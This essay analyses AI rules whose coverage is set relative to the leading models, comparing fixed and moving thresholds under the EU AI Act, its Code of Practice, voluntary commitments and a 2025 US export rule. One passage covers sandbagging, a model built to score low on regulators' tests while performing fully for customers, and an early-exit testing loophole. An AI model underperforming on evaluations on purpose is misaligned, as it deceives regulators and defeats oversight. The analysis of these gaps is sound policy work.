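# How AI rules tied to the leading models change what developers do

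## What a relative trigger is and what it might reward

Laws and company policies on artificial intelligence increasingly single out a small class of the most capable general-purpose models and give their developers extra duties, such as testing for dangerous abilities, reporting to a regulator, and protecting the model from theft. The most common way to identify these models is to set a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic steps (floating-point operations, or FLOP) used to train a model. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP, and a 2023 US executive order attached reporting duties to models above 10²⁶. Heim and Koessler (2024), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, defend training compute as a first filter because it is easy to measure, known before training starts, and roughly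 correlated with what a model can do.

A number of this kind is a *fixed floor*, a level of compute, capability or revenue set in advance, above which obligations apply whatever anyone else does. A *relative trigger* instead applies obligations based on how a model or developer compares with others, usually with the most capable one. The *coverage line* is the level at which obligations begin. Under a fixed floor it stays in place until a legislator or an agency changes it, while under a relative trigger it moves with the *leader*, the developer of the most capable model at the time.

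Relative triggers come in two main designs. A *ranking rule* covers the top N models or developers. A *distance rule* covers everything within a set distance of the leader, measured in any unit. Heim and Koessler describe a threshold set one order of magnitude (a factor of ten) below the highest-compute model. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), a proposal for outside audits of AI companies, uses time instead and counts models as frontier if they are "no more than a year behind the state-of-the-art" on broad tests. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, uses a similar definition, under which a model is frontier if it beats everything that has been in wide use for at least twelve months, so the threshold is the best model in wide use a year earlier.

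Some definitions that look relative are actually fixed. California's SB 1047, a bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, at one stage covered any model expected to perform as well as one trained on 10²⁶ FLOP "in 2024". The Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* treats this as a way to future-proof the compute number. It was, but because the comparison year never changes, it sets a fixed capability threshold. *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), by Anderljung and colleagues, considers a more unusual variant that would cover only models that exceed the best ones already shown to lack dangerous abilities. That threshold moves with evidence about safety, so the leader can advance without changing it.

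### Five developers

An invented example shows how much the designs differ. Developers A to E have models that score 100, 97, 94, 88 and 80 on an agreed test of capability. A ranking rule covers the top two models, a distance rule covers models within 5 points of the leader, and a fixed floor covers models that score at least 90. Each row after the first starts again from the original scores.

| What happens | Top two | Within 5 points of the leader | Floor at 90 |
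|---|---|---|---|
| Starting scores | A, B | A, B | A, B, C |
| A rises to 110 | A, B | A | A, B, C |
| C rises to 98 | A, C | A, B, C | A, B, C |
| A withdraws its model | B, C | B, C | B, C |

When A rises to 110, the distance rule's line moves from 95 to 105 and no longer covers B, although B's model hasn't changed. Under the ranking rule, B loses its duties when C overtakes it, also without any change to B's model. If A leaves the market, both relative rules start to cover C, although C has done nothing. The floor is the only rule under which a developer's coverage depends on its own model alone.

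The two relative designs also cover different numbers of developers when scores are close together. If all five developers scored between 96 and 100, the distance rule would cover all five and the ranking rule would still cover two.

### The case for comparing

The best argument for a relative trigger is about where new dangers appear first. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) treats a model's performance as a function of the money spent on training compute, $p = f_c(i)$. The function improves over time because chips get cheaper per operation and algorithms need fewer operations. As a result, the money needed to reach a given performance falls, which the paper calls the access effect, and the performance achievable with a given sum rises, which it calls the performance effect. The access effect can be large. Training an image classifier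 to 93% accuracy on ImageNet, a standard photograph test, cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

Suppose that some "Capability X" appears above a certain level of performance. The biggest spender reaches it first. As efficiency improves further, companies with middling budgets reach it too, and eventually individuals do, but by then the same gains have taken the biggest spender to something newer. The leaders therefore keep reaching new capabilities, including dangerous ones, before everyone else. Pilz and colleagues conclude that oversight of the largest spenders addresses the most severe risks "at least for a time". A relative trigger is meant to make that oversight follow the leaders automatically.

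The model is conceptual, and its slopes are not presented as measured. It also allows for exceptions. AlphaFold, a system that predicts the shapes of proteins, took about 10²⁰ FLOP, a thousandth of what OpenAI used for GPT-3 in the same period. Specialised biological tools like it could matter for weapons, but a trigger based on general capability would miss them. There may also be ceilings beyond which extra performance adds little real-world use. Near a ceiling the followers close the gap, producing the bunched field of the example, and a distance rule stops being selective.

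The second argument for a relative trigger is that it keeps the regulator's workload steadier. Training runs keep growing, so a fixed compute threshold catches more models every year. *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (Kumar and Manning, 2025) forecasts a median of 165 models above 10²⁵ FLOP by the end of 2028, while the number of new models within a factor of ten of the largest run stays at a median of 14 to 16 a year. An office can plan for fifteen models a year. A regulator could instead keep revising the fixed threshold, but US agencies revise rules slowly. *Defining “Frontier AI”* (Van Arsdale and Frazier, 2023) reports estimates of six months to over four years to issue a rule, with an average of 3.5 years at the Food and Drug Administration. A threshold that adjusts automatically avoids this wait, at least in principle. However, the same paper notes that a federal regulation that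 borrows an outside technical standard must name a particular version of it and cannot update along with it. An agency that wanted to tie its threshold to a public leaderboard might therefore need Congress to authorize it first, though this is an inference from the general rule.

Another argument for a *relative* threshold is that it would spare small developers. Heim and Koessler estimate that the compute for a 10²⁵ run costs about $7 million and for a 10²⁶ run about $70 million, and the computing power a dollar buys has doubled roughly every two years. A fixed compute threshold therefore reaches companies with less and less money. Maldonado, in *AI's Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, calls the result a "compliance tax" on developers whose models pose nothing like catastrophic risk, and wants a definition that evolves with the technology. This is the weakest of the three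 arguments, because simpler rules would also protect small developers. A regulator can exempt companies by revenue, or cover large companies regardless of the properties of their individual models, as a Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) proposes.

Regulators still need to use judgement when a threshold moves with the leading models. Heim and Koessler want officials to keep the power to adjust even a dynamic threshold, and *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) recommends mechanisms to replace the metric itself when it stops working.

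If developers respond to where the threshold is, a relative trigger could have three side effects. A developer might stay just behind the leader to escape the duties. A follower might copy the leader's abilities a few months later without taking on the duties they triggered for the leader. And someone might have a reason to move the threshold.

### Holding back

Take B in the example, with a model at 97 and the distance rule's line at 95. B can release the model and carry the duties, or release a weaker version at 94 and carry none. Write $\pi(s)$ for the yearly profit from a model that scores $s$, before any compliance cost, and $K$ for the yearly cost of compliance. Releasing in full earns $\pi(97) - K$. Holding back earns $\pi(94)$. Holding back pays when

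$$K > \pi(97) - \pi(94),$$

that is, when the avoided cost of compliance exceeds the profit lost by being less capable.

In an invented example, compliance costs B $30 million a year, and B can avoid it by releasing a version three points weaker. If each point of capability brings in $5 million a year, the weaker version loses B $15 million and saves $30 million, so B comes out $15 million ahead. If each point brings in $40 million, B would give up $120 million to save $30 million, so it releases the full model. B breaks even at $10 million a point.

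Developers just inside the line are the ones tempted to lower their scores. A cannot escape the rule by lowering its score a few points, because the line is measured from A's own score. It would have to fall more than 5 points behind B, to below 92, and lose the profit from over eight points. Under the top-two rule, it would have to fall below C.

A fixed floor would produce the same inequality, but a relative trigger adds the option to wait for the line to rise. Suppose each point is worth $40 million a year, so B would never hold back permanently, and B expects A to jump to 110 next month. The line would then be at 105, and B could sell its full model without duties. Staying at 94 for a month costs B about $10 million. If the $30 million is a one-off bill for testing before release, waiting saves $20 million net. If it is a running cost that would stop anyway when A jumps, waiting saves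 only $2.5 million, and B should release now. A relative trigger with heavy duties before release therefore rewards short delays behind a fast-moving leader, while a fixed floor does not, because its line doesn't move.

There is reason to think the profit lost is large at the very top. Pilz and colleagues note that where AI models compete head to head, as in trading or litigation, a small lead can bring outsized gains. The theory of races also suggests large losses. Armstrong and colleagues found in 2016 that the value of arriving first can weaken the incentive to be safe, and *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) builds on that line of work. In the "pacing profile" that *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) analyses, a firm that is behind always races, while the firm in front runs a chosen distance ahead of what safety research can handle and then pauses. That model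 covers a danger the firms share and includes no duties that attach to being near the front. It therefore describes the incentive to race that a compliance cost would have to overcome, but it cannot show whether such a cost would be enough.

The inequality also oversimplifies B's profit by treating it as a plain function of its score. *The Backfiring Effect of Weak AI Safety Regulation* (2025) analyses a game between the maker of a general model and a company that adapts it, with a minimum standard for each. The maker compares ignoring the standard with just meeting it, much as B compares two releases. The maker's choice does not reduce to a simple condition on the level of the standard, because it also depends on how the two companies bargain.

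A developer can also pretend to hold back, which loses less profit than actually doing so. Heim and Koessler think training compute is hard to game, since a developer that uses less of it with the same methods gets a weaker model. Capability tests are easier to game, because a company can design a model to do badly on the official test and well at the real work, or have it underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. If B's model scores 94 for the regulator and performs at 97 for customers, B loses almost no profit and the condition holds at almost any cost of compliance. So the choice of measure probably matters more than the size of the duties, and a relative trigger based on capability tests encourages developers to fake weaker performance before they actually hold back. *From Linear Risk to Emergent Harm* (Paz, 2025), a white paper, claims that regulated firms in general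 try to "minimise formal exposure rather than substantive impact", but it offers no data. There is little evidence on AI developers, so firmer evidence on whether firms respond to relative lines has to come from elsewhere, for instance from banks whose capital surcharge depends on their size relative to other banks.

### Copying without obligations

Suppose that in the example, models scoring above 95 are dangerous because they can give serious help to someone trying to build a weapon. At the start, the distance rule's line is also at 95, so it covers exactly the dangerous models. Then A rises to 110, which moves the line to 105. B's model, at 97, is as dangerous as before, but B no longer has any duties. C is now a *fast follower*, a developer that reaches the leader's earlier capabilities within months, often at lower cost. It climbs to 100, the score A had when A was required to test and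 report. C has to do neither, because its model is below the new line.

C might get there by *distillation*, training its model on the outputs of a stronger one to gain much of that model's ability. Maldonado lists distillation among several techniques that produce smaller models with much of a larger model's behaviour at a fraction of the cost. If C then publishes an *open-weight* model, one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run, the ability spreads to people whom no later duty on C would cover. Pilz and colleagues call that kind of diffusion irreversible. The developer of a *closed* model, which users can reach only through that developer, can still add safeguards or cut off access.

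A fixed floor may not solve this, depending on what it measures. A floor at a capability of 95 would catch B and C. A floor in training compute might miss C, since distillation is meant to avoid the large training run. *Frontier AI Regulation* describes a related gap, in which someone takes an open model just under a compute line and trains it further until it is over. The proposed remedy is minimal requirements on open release for models one or two orders of magnitude below the line.

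Whether a relative trigger should leave C uncovered depends on what makes a model risky. Kumar and Manning say the case for a threshold tied to the frontier depends on whether the risk comes from the absolute amount of compute or the amount relative to the frontier. If A's model at 100 was risky because nobody knew what it could do, much of that will be known from A's tests by the time C arrives, and defenders may have had months to prepare. Pilz and colleagues say that leaders can use their stronger models to find software flaws before weaker models are used to exploit them. But they single out biotechnology as a field where attack may be much easier than defence, and there a lead of some months might help little. If a model at 95 is dangerous regardless of who got there first, the coverage line has moved above a dangerous model. The same model can fit the first case in one domain and the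 second in another, and a single coverage line cannot be right for both.

Followers copy because copying is cheap, and they would do so under a fixed floor or no rule at all. The relative trigger adds to that incentive by saving them the cost of compliance, which is $30 million a year in the example. A fast follower that has no duties under the rule is therefore evidence that the rule leaves a gap, but not yet evidence that the rule caused anyone to follow.

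### Moving the line

People who worry that a leader will "raise the line" to its own advantage may mean either of two things. They may mean the coverage line, which determines who has duties at all, so raising it frees some developers from their duties. Or they may mean an *indexed requirement*, a standard that the best performer sets and everyone must meet, so raising it makes everyone's duties heavier.

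When A's new model scores 110, the coverage line rises to 105, which frees B, a rival just behind, from the duties. It also frees A's older model, which scored 100, if A still sells it. A's new model remains covered. If the duties on the old model cost A $10 million a year and B's duties cost B $30 million, A saves $10 million a year while its competitor saves $30 million. A has its own commercial reasons to build the better model, and the change in the line adds at most a small incentive, or perhaps a small disincentive.

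An indexed requirement reverses this. Suppose a rule says that every developer's model must refuse dangerous requests at a rate within 5 percentage points of the best model's. A refuses 90% of them, B 86% and C 85%, so everyone complies. If A then improves to 96%, the requirement rises to 91%, and B and C must spend money or leave the market, while A already complies. The leader therefore gains from raising the line, especially if it holds the patents or data that the others now need. The public may also gain, since models on the market would refuse more dangerous requests, a benefit that raising the coverage line did not bring.

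The leader could also want to *lower* a coverage line. If A had released at 99 instead of 100, the distance rule's line would have been at 94, and C would have had duties. A could in principle burden C this way, but at $40 million a point it would spend $40 million to impose a $30 million cost on C, and would recover only the business that C lost. A leader that sells its own model would therefore rarely bother. A company that gives the reference model away, or a government that sponsors it, does not depend on selling it and may move the line at little cost to itself, for reasons unrelated to the market for that model.

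## The EU AI Act's comparison with the most advanced models

In July 2023 Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made safety promises to the US government, including a promise to have both employees and outsiders test their systems before release. In the White House's *Voluntary AI Commitments*, promises about particular models applied only to generative models "overall more powerful than the current industry frontier". To be covered, a new model had to surpass the models already released, including GPT-4, Claude 2, PaLM 2 and Titan.

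This is a relative trigger that covers only models more capable than the current leader. In the five-developer example, where A's model scores 100, B could sign, raise its own model from 97 to 100, match A's in every ability, and be bound by none of the model-specific promises. At 101, all of them would apply. CNAS (2023), a Washington think tank, pointed out three days after the announcement that the promises did not cover systems "less capable or as capable" as GPT-4.

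Whether the threshold could move depends on the word "current". If it means July 2023, the named models set a fixed threshold, much as "in 2024" did in California's SB 1047. The promises would then cover a model released in 2024 that beat GPT-4, even if a rival already had something better. If "current" means the day of each release, the promises cover only models that set a new record, and a developer is exempt as long as its models trail the leader's.

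The companies intended the promises to last until regulation on the same issues came into force. That could take years, which fits a threshold that rises as new models are released. But a dated document that refers to "currently released models" and then lists them reads most naturally as a description of the market that month. *White House Announces Voluntary AI Governance Commitments from Seven Leading Companies* (2023), a note by the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, described the promises as covering "only the next generation" of models. In July 2023, however, both readings covered the same models, so early commentary can't show which is right. The fixed reading seems slightly better, because it gives the list of names a purpose. The promises were voluntary, so no court or agency had to choose between the two.

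Ten months later, the UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) used different wording, defining frontier AI as highly capable general-purpose models that "match or exceed the capabilities present in the most advanced models". TechRepublic's *AI Seoul Summit* lists 16 initial signatories. B at 100 is now covered, because a tie is enough. Because "models" is plural, a model that trails the leader may still be covered by matching another of the most advanced models. The threshold is therefore the weakest member of a leading group, but the definition doesn't specify the group's size.

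The EU's AI Act uses almost the same words, and there they carry fines.

### From the definition to the duties

Article 3(64) of the Act defines *high-impact capabilities* as those that match or exceed the capabilities recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models. Article 3(65) defines a systemic risk as one "specific to" high-impact capabilities. Under these definitions, the risk from an ability is no longer "systemic" once the ability is no longer among the most advanced, which is the gap described in the copying example.

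Such a definition is hard to apply, so the EU AI Act's *Article 51* also presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities once its training compute passes 10²⁵ FLOP. The model's provider (the Act's word for the company that puts it on the market) must notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model crossing the threshold or of learning that it will. The Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) expect providers to estimate their compute before a large training run begins, so a notification may arrive months before there is a model to test. The guidelines do not bind the courts, but the Commission bases its enforcement on them.

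A provider of a model with systemic risk has to evaluate it, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand access to a model and fine its provider up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins*, 2026).

Models below the compute threshold can still be subject to the duties for models with systemic risk. A model trained on 5 × 10²⁴ FLOP that equals the most advanced model has high-impact capabilities, and its provider must meet those duties from the moment the model has them. The provider doesn't have to notify the Commission, though, because under the guidelines only compute triggers that requirement. The Commission would have to find such a model itself. It can then designate the model as one with systemic risk, on its own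 initiative or after an alert from its scientific panel.

The guidelines treat everything a provider does to a model after its large training run, including distilling it, as part of the same model's life. Technology's Legal Edge's *European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), another law firm's account, concludes that the compute of the original counts towards its smaller variants. A leader therefore can't avoid its duties by distilling its own model into a smaller one. The rules are harder to apply to a rival that trains on the leader's answers, because it isn't modifying the leader's model and usually can't know how much compute the original took. If the rival's own training run stays under 10²⁵ FLOP, probably nobody will notify the Commission about its model.

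Article 51 also requires the Commission to amend the thresholds when this is necessary for them "to reflect the state of the art". The Commission does so by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation, and it had adopted none when it issued the guidelines in July 2025. The compute threshold is thus meant to follow the frontier, but it moves only when the Commission acts. The growing number of models above 10²⁵ is a reason to raise it. If the Commission raised it to 10²⁶, the presumption would no longer apply to a follower's model trained on 3 × 10²⁵. The follower would not have to make a case for this, and the burden of showing that the model was among the most advanced would pass to the Commission.

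### What a rebuttal has to show

Article 52(2) lets a provider argue, with its notification, that its model "exceptionally" presents no systemic risk despite crossing the threshold. The provider would usually do this by showing that the model lacks high-impact capabilities. The European Commission puts the burden of proof on the provider, whose arguments must "manifestly" call the presumption into question. It asks for benchmark results, or forecasts of them if the model isn't finished, and strongly advises adding details such as the architecture, the number of parameters and the training data. It will also consider how far the model's compute exceeds the threshold, so a model at 1.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP starts with a stronger case than one at 9 × 10²⁵.

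A provider can instead concede that its model has the capabilities and argue that they cause no systemic risk. Safeguards don't support that argument because, according to the guidelines, a model made safe by its safeguards still poses the risk, and somebody has to keep managing it.

Filing a rebuttal does not suspend the duties. If the Commission accepts the rebuttal, the duties end on the day it tells the provider, and the provider must notify the Commission again if the facts behind the decision change substantially. If the Commission rejects it, the duties will have applied all along. The guidelines set no deadline for the decision.

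This weakens the incentive to hold back. In the earlier example B gave up $15 million a year in profit to save $30 million in compliance costs. Under the Act B saves the money only if the Commission agrees. If B puts the chance of that at $q$, holding back pays when

$$q \times 30 > 15,$$

so B has to think it more likely than not that it will win. If half of the $30 million has gone on testing and paperwork by the time the decision arrives, only $15 million is left to save, and holding back does not pay at any $q$ below certainty. A developer that is behind anyway is in a different position. It gives up no profit, so a rebuttal costs it little more than the lawyers. The Act gives followers something to gain from being behind, but it gives hardly anyone a reason to fall behind on purpose. This is an inference from the procedure and invented costs, since there is no evidence yet of a developer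 making the choice.

### A model at last year's frontier

Whether a rule covers a new model depends heavily on which models the rule compares it with. The research group Epoch AI combines many benchmark results into one number, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5 led the index at 150 in August 2025, and GPT-6 Astra scored 167 in September 2026. GPT-4, the strongest model when developers made the White House promises, scores about 126. The table applies each wording to a new model released in September 2026, regardless of whether its developer had signed anything.

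| Score of the new model | White House, line fixed in 2023 | White House, moving line | Seoul and the AI Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 170 | Covered | Covered | Covered |
| 167 | Covered | Not covered | Covered |
| 150 | Covered | Not covered | Depends on which models are "the most advanced" |

Suppose a fast follower trained the model at 150 with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP. The Act presumes that the model has high-impact capabilities, and the follower files a rebuttal. It has a serious case, because its model neither matches nor exceeds GPT-6 Astra. The European Commission has written that it does not consider the standard "to refer to a fixed level of capabilities", and that it will compare a model with the most advanced ones "at the time of notification". On that reading, it doesn't matter that 150 was the best score in the world thirteen months earlier.

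The Commission could answer that the leading group is wide enough to include a model at 150. The guidelines don't define the group by a period or by a distance from the leader. A twelve-month limit would narrowly exclude the model, which matches the frontier of thirteen months ago, while a limit of 20 points below the leader would include it. The Commission could also argue that an ability that is still dangerous should count, because the guidelines say the level will change "as capabilities increase and risks evolve", which mentions risks as well as capabilities.

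Early notification may also help the Commission, because the follower is then compared with an older and weaker frontier than the one at release. If the follower planned its run in February 2026, it should have notified then, when the frontier was at about 158, by linear interpolation between the two scores. Its forecast of 150 would have been 8 points behind the leader instead of 17.

A single index can also hide a model's strengths in particular areas. A model that is 17 points behind overall may equal the leader at biology or at breaking into computers. The definition refers to capabilities, but it is unclear whether matching the leader in one is enough or the model has to match it in all of them. If the Commission accepted the rebuttal, it could still designate the model later. Designation requires capabilities *or an impact* equivalent to those of the most advanced models, judged by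 criteria in Annex XIII of the EU AI Act that include the model's size, data and training compute. According to the European Commission's answers on AI agents, a model's autonomy or its use of tools can be decisive. The impact test is the better way to designate a model that trails the leader, because a model with millions of users has a large impact whatever its rank. The capability test, like the definition, compares the model with the most advanced models, which keep changing.

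The wording allows the model at 150 to escape, and the Commission's explanation of it makes that easier. The main obstacle is officials' discretion over how many models they count as the most advanced and how much proof they require.

The provider of a model that led a year ago has no such chance. If it notified the Commission in August 2025 of a model scoring 150, then the best available, no rebuttal based on capabilities could have succeeded. The model is now far behind, but the rebuttal has to come with the notification, and the reassessment in Article 52(5) of the EU AI Act is for models that the Commission has designated. The provider apparently keeps its duties for the older model, while the provider of a new model with the same score may avoid them. A rule based only on distance from the leading model would have freed both providers from those duties. Treating two equally capable models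 differently because of their notification dates is hard to defend on grounds of risk, unless one thinks that the tests on the older model made the newer one safer.

It is unknown whether any provider has succeeded with a rebuttal. The only evidence available to outsiders is indirect: the list of models with systemic risk that Article 52(6) requires the Commission to publish. A model could be missing from that list because the Commission accepted a rebuttal or because the provider failed to notify the Commission.

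### Putting a number on "most advanced"

A study for the Commission's Joint Research Centre shows what a more precise comparison might look like. Hobbhahn, Hovy and Vanschoren (2025), in *A Proposal to Identify High-Impact Capabilities in General-Purpose AI Models*, combine benchmarks into one score, with weights from a statistical method that finds the dimension along which models differ most. Their illustration uses four tests, of broad knowledge (MMLU-Pro), graduate-level science (GPQA-diamond), hard mathematics (MATH-level-5) and programming (HumanEval), each scored from 0 to 1:

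$$S = 2.60\,M + 3.27\,G + 2.30\,H + 1.98\,P - 5.25,$$

where $M$, $G$, $H$ and $P$ are the four results in that order. The coverage line is the score of a reference model. They use GPT-4o, which gives 0.99, and leave the real choice to the regulator. The study is outside advice and does not state the Commission's position.

GPT-4o came out in May 2024, so by 2025 it was about a year old and no longer the best model. A regulator that kept the same lag in late 2026 would choose something like GPT-5 as its reference. The follower at 150 would match it exactly and be covered, but it would not be covered if the reference were GPT-6 Astra. Whether the follower is covered therefore depends on which model the regulator chooses, and Hobbhahn and colleagues rightly treat that choice as a matter of law and policy that statistics can't settle.

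They also want the threshold updated every six months, and accept that some models will fall below it each time. If the recent trend of about 14 points a year on Epoch's index continues, each update would raise the threshold by about 7 points. A developer could then predict roughly when the duties on a model would end, which would restore the incentive to wait that the rebuttal procedure mostly removes.

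One of the study's money-saving ideas would make a benchmark threshold even easier to game. To avoid running the full set of tests on weak models, the study suggests stopping early if a model scores below 65% on MMLU-Pro. An invented model that scores 75% on MMLU-Pro, 55% on GPQA-diamond, 75% on MATH-level-5 and 90% on HumanEval has a combined score of 2.01, about twice the threshold. If the developer lowers the MMLU-Pro score to 64%, the combined score is still 1.72, far above the threshold, but nobody will calculate it because testing will have stopped. The percentages in the proposal are illustrative, and the regulator could set them lower, but any early exit based on one test lets a developer avoid the remaining tests by doing badly on that one.

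Hobbhahn and colleagues discuss such tactics and offer three defences. A poor result on a well-known benchmark damages a developer's reputation, a ban on training on the test questions would catch some manipulation, and the regulator's own result should prevail if it is higher than the developer's by the same method. The reputational defence works well against a developer that has to publish its scores, but less well if the regulator and customers see different results. The regulator's own testing seems the strongest of the three, but it needs a finished model, and developers often notify the regulator before they have one.

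### Lighter duties under the Code of Practice

A provider that fails to avoid classification may still get lighter duties. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which providers can voluntarily use to show that they comply with the Act, reduces the duties for a "similarly safe or safer model", meaning one that compares well with a "safe reference model". The reference model must have been on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 or, if it came later, have been through the full risk assessment, with a report to the Commission's AI Office. There must also be no other reason to think the reference model's risks are unacceptable. The new model must score no higher than the reference model on relevant benchmarks, within a small margin, and must raise no materially different danger.

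With this relief, the provider does not have to bring in outside evaluators before release, give them free access afterwards, or publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every risk identified, the provider can also skip updating that report every six months. It must still notify, assess the risks, run its own evaluations, report to the AI Office and track serious incidents.

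A company following the leader will rarely qualify by comparing its model with the leader's. The provider needs enough insight into the reference model, which the European Commission assumes it has if it built that model itself. For another company's model, the Code assumes this only if the provider has all the information it would need for a full assessment, including the model's parameters. A company that has copied GPT-5's abilities through its public interface does not have this information. With an open-weight reference model, it would at least have the parameters, though perhaps not the rest.

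OpenAI, on the other hand, could use GPT-5 as the reference for its own later and smaller models if GPT-5 had met the conditions. *The EU Code of Practice*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, calls the clause broad and gives a similar example of a developer that trains three sizes of a model together and relies on its safety case for the largest. The clause mostly helps companies that have already done the safety work once, which often means the leader. Because it compares a model with one particular predecessor, a new record elsewhere in the industry doesn't affect the comparison. The clause addresses the reasonable part of the follower's complaint, that nobody should have to repeat tests on well-understood abilities, but only for developers who can see the earlier tests.

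The Code also contains an indexed requirement. Signatories promise evaluations that are at least "state of the art", which the glossary defines as going beyond the best practice that providers already accept. If A develops a better way to bring out a model's hidden abilities, B and C may have to adopt it, even though the coverage line hasn't moved. They can keep using a less advanced method only if it conclusively rules out the risk.

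A further exemption covers the security duties, which are meant to keep thieves from copying a model's parameters. These duties do not apply to a model whose capabilities are "inferior" to those of at least one open-weight model, presumably because nobody needs to steal a model when a better one is free to download. Suppose a closed model scores 150 and the best open-weight model scores 145. The closed model's developer must protect its parameters. If another company then publishes an open-weight model that scores 152, the developer may stop protecting them, though its own model has not changed. That is sensible if the open model is better at everything. But if the closed model is weaker overall and better at designing pathogens, a comparison of total scores would leave the more dangerous model unguarded, and the Code does not specify how to compare the two.

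## The 2025 US export rule tied to the best open-weight model

The United States added a comparison with the best open-weight model to its export law six months before the EU's Code of Practice used a similar one to decide which developers must guard their models' parameters. The US rule, *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), came from the Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that licenses exports of sensitive technology. The rule mainly restricted exports of advanced chips, but it also created an export category, 4E091, for a model's trained parameters, or weights.

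The category covered the parameters, or weights, of AI models trained with 10²⁶ or more operations. Sending these weights abroad required a licence for every destination. An exception let companies based in the United States or 18 partner countries keep weights in most of the world if they met security conditions. For companies based elsewhere, such as in India or Brazil, the bureau would refuse a licence by default. Customers anywhere could still use the models over the internet.

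The rule had two exemptions tied to open-weight models. Published weights needed no licence, because the bureau judged that the benefits of open-weight models outweighed the risks for the time being. A closed model was also exempt if it was less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model. The bureau explained that anyone with bad intentions can download the open model, and so "will have no incentive to divert the model weights of less powerful closed models".

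The same reasoning probably lies behind the Code's exemption from its security duties. It has merit, but it leads to a different kind of threshold from the one in the AI Act's definition. The threshold is tied to the best model that anyone can download, so it trails the leading model by as much as open-weight models lag behind closed ones.

### How the line would have moved

The legal text turns the comparison of power into a comparison of training compute. Note 2 to the category exempts a closed model trained with "fewer 'operations' than the number needed, based on the most efficient 'published' methods", to match the best published model on a combination of widely used benchmarks. If $C^*$ is that number, the coverage line is

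$$L = \max(10^{26},\, C^*).$$

Suppose matching the best open model would take $3 \times 10^{26}$ operations. A closed model trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations would then be exempt, but one trained with $4 \times 10^{26}$ would not.

The line depends on how much compute others would need to match the open model, not on how much its developer used. If a developer used an efficient secret method to train an open model on $8 \times 10^{25}$ operations, and others could match it only with $2 \times 10^{26}$, the line would rise to the higher figure. A developer that publishes its weights but keeps its methods secret can therefore raise the line further than one that publishes both.

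The conversion into compute also weakens the rationale. The Bureau of Industry and Security noted that closed developers' proprietary methods get more capability out of the same compute. If a closed developer needs half the operations that published methods need, its model trained with $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations is as capable as one trained with $4 \times 10^{26}$ using published methods. That model is stronger than the open model in the example and worth stealing, but the legal text still exempts it.

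The last sentence of Note 2 would have made this worse over time. It provides that the number of operations "should not decrease with algorithmic improvements". This was meant to give certainty, since a better published method could otherwise cut $C^*$ from $3 \times 10^{26}$ to $1.5 \times 10^{26}$, and the model trained on $2 \times 10^{26}$ operations would need a licence again after copies had gone abroad. But with the threshold fixed at $3 \times 10^{26}$, developers could use the better method to train closed models that are well ahead of the open one and still below the threshold.

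An exporter could ask the bureau to classify its model, or do so itself using the bureau's guidance or technical opinions from the US AI Safety Institute and the Department of Energy. A new open release would therefore have changed the legal position at once, but a cautious exporter would probably have waited for an official number.

### The clause in January 2025

The exemption for weaker closed models made no difference when the bureau issued the rule. The bureau knew of no open-weight model trained on more than 10²⁶ operations, and the rule's own method of counting confirms how far away that was. It multiplies the number of parameters by the number of training data points, and the result by six. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which took more compute to train than the other leading open models, had 405 billion parameters and 15.6 trillion tokens (word fragments) of training data:

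$$6 \times (4.05 \times 10^{11}) \times (1.56 \times 10^{13}) \approx 3.8 \times 10^{25}.$$

Meta had described its methods, so no other developer would have needed more compute than Meta used to match its model. $C^*$, the compute needed to match the best open-weight model, was therefore below 10²⁶ operations, and the threshold for control stayed at 10²⁶. Every closed model that the clause could have exempted was already outside the controlled category.

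An open model made with Meta's methods would have needed about 2.6 times as much compute to move the line. The Chinese company DeepSeek may have pushed that point further away when it released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024. The model uses 37 billion of its parameters for each token and trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which comes to about $3.3 \times 10^{24}$ operations, less than a tenth of Llama's. DeepSeek also published its methods. If they are the most efficient ones available and keep working at larger scale, an open model would have to match what those methods could produce with 30 times DeepSeek-V3's compute before the line moved. An efficient open release can therefore delay the exemption, provided its developer explains how the model was made.

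Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply. On 13 May the bureau announced that it would rescind the rule and told its enforcement staff not to apply it. Nobody had to obey the controls on weights, so there is no behaviour to observe, and the claims below about incentives are inferences from the rule's text.

### What a release would have been worth

The rule gave developers almost no reason to limit their models. In the earlier example, B compared the cost of compliance with the profit it would lose by selling a weaker model. Here, to qualify for the exemption for weaker models, B would have to sell a model no better than one customers can download free, and it would probably lose most of its profit. A developer with better methods than the public ones could qualify and lose less profit, because it could use less compute than the open model requires and still sell a stronger model.

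The rule treated copying more strictly than the EU does, but left a large gap for developers who published their weights. If more than 10% of a model's training operations used unpublished data from a single other model, the developer had to add the operations spent on generating that data. If the other model was closed, the developer also had to add all the operations used to train it. A follower that spent $2 \times 10^{25}$ operations on distilling a closed model trained on $2 \times 10^{26}$ would therefore have had a total above $2.2 \times 10^{26}$, and 4E091 would have covered its model. If the follower had published its weights, 4E091 would not have covered the model, which could then have become the reference for other developers' models.

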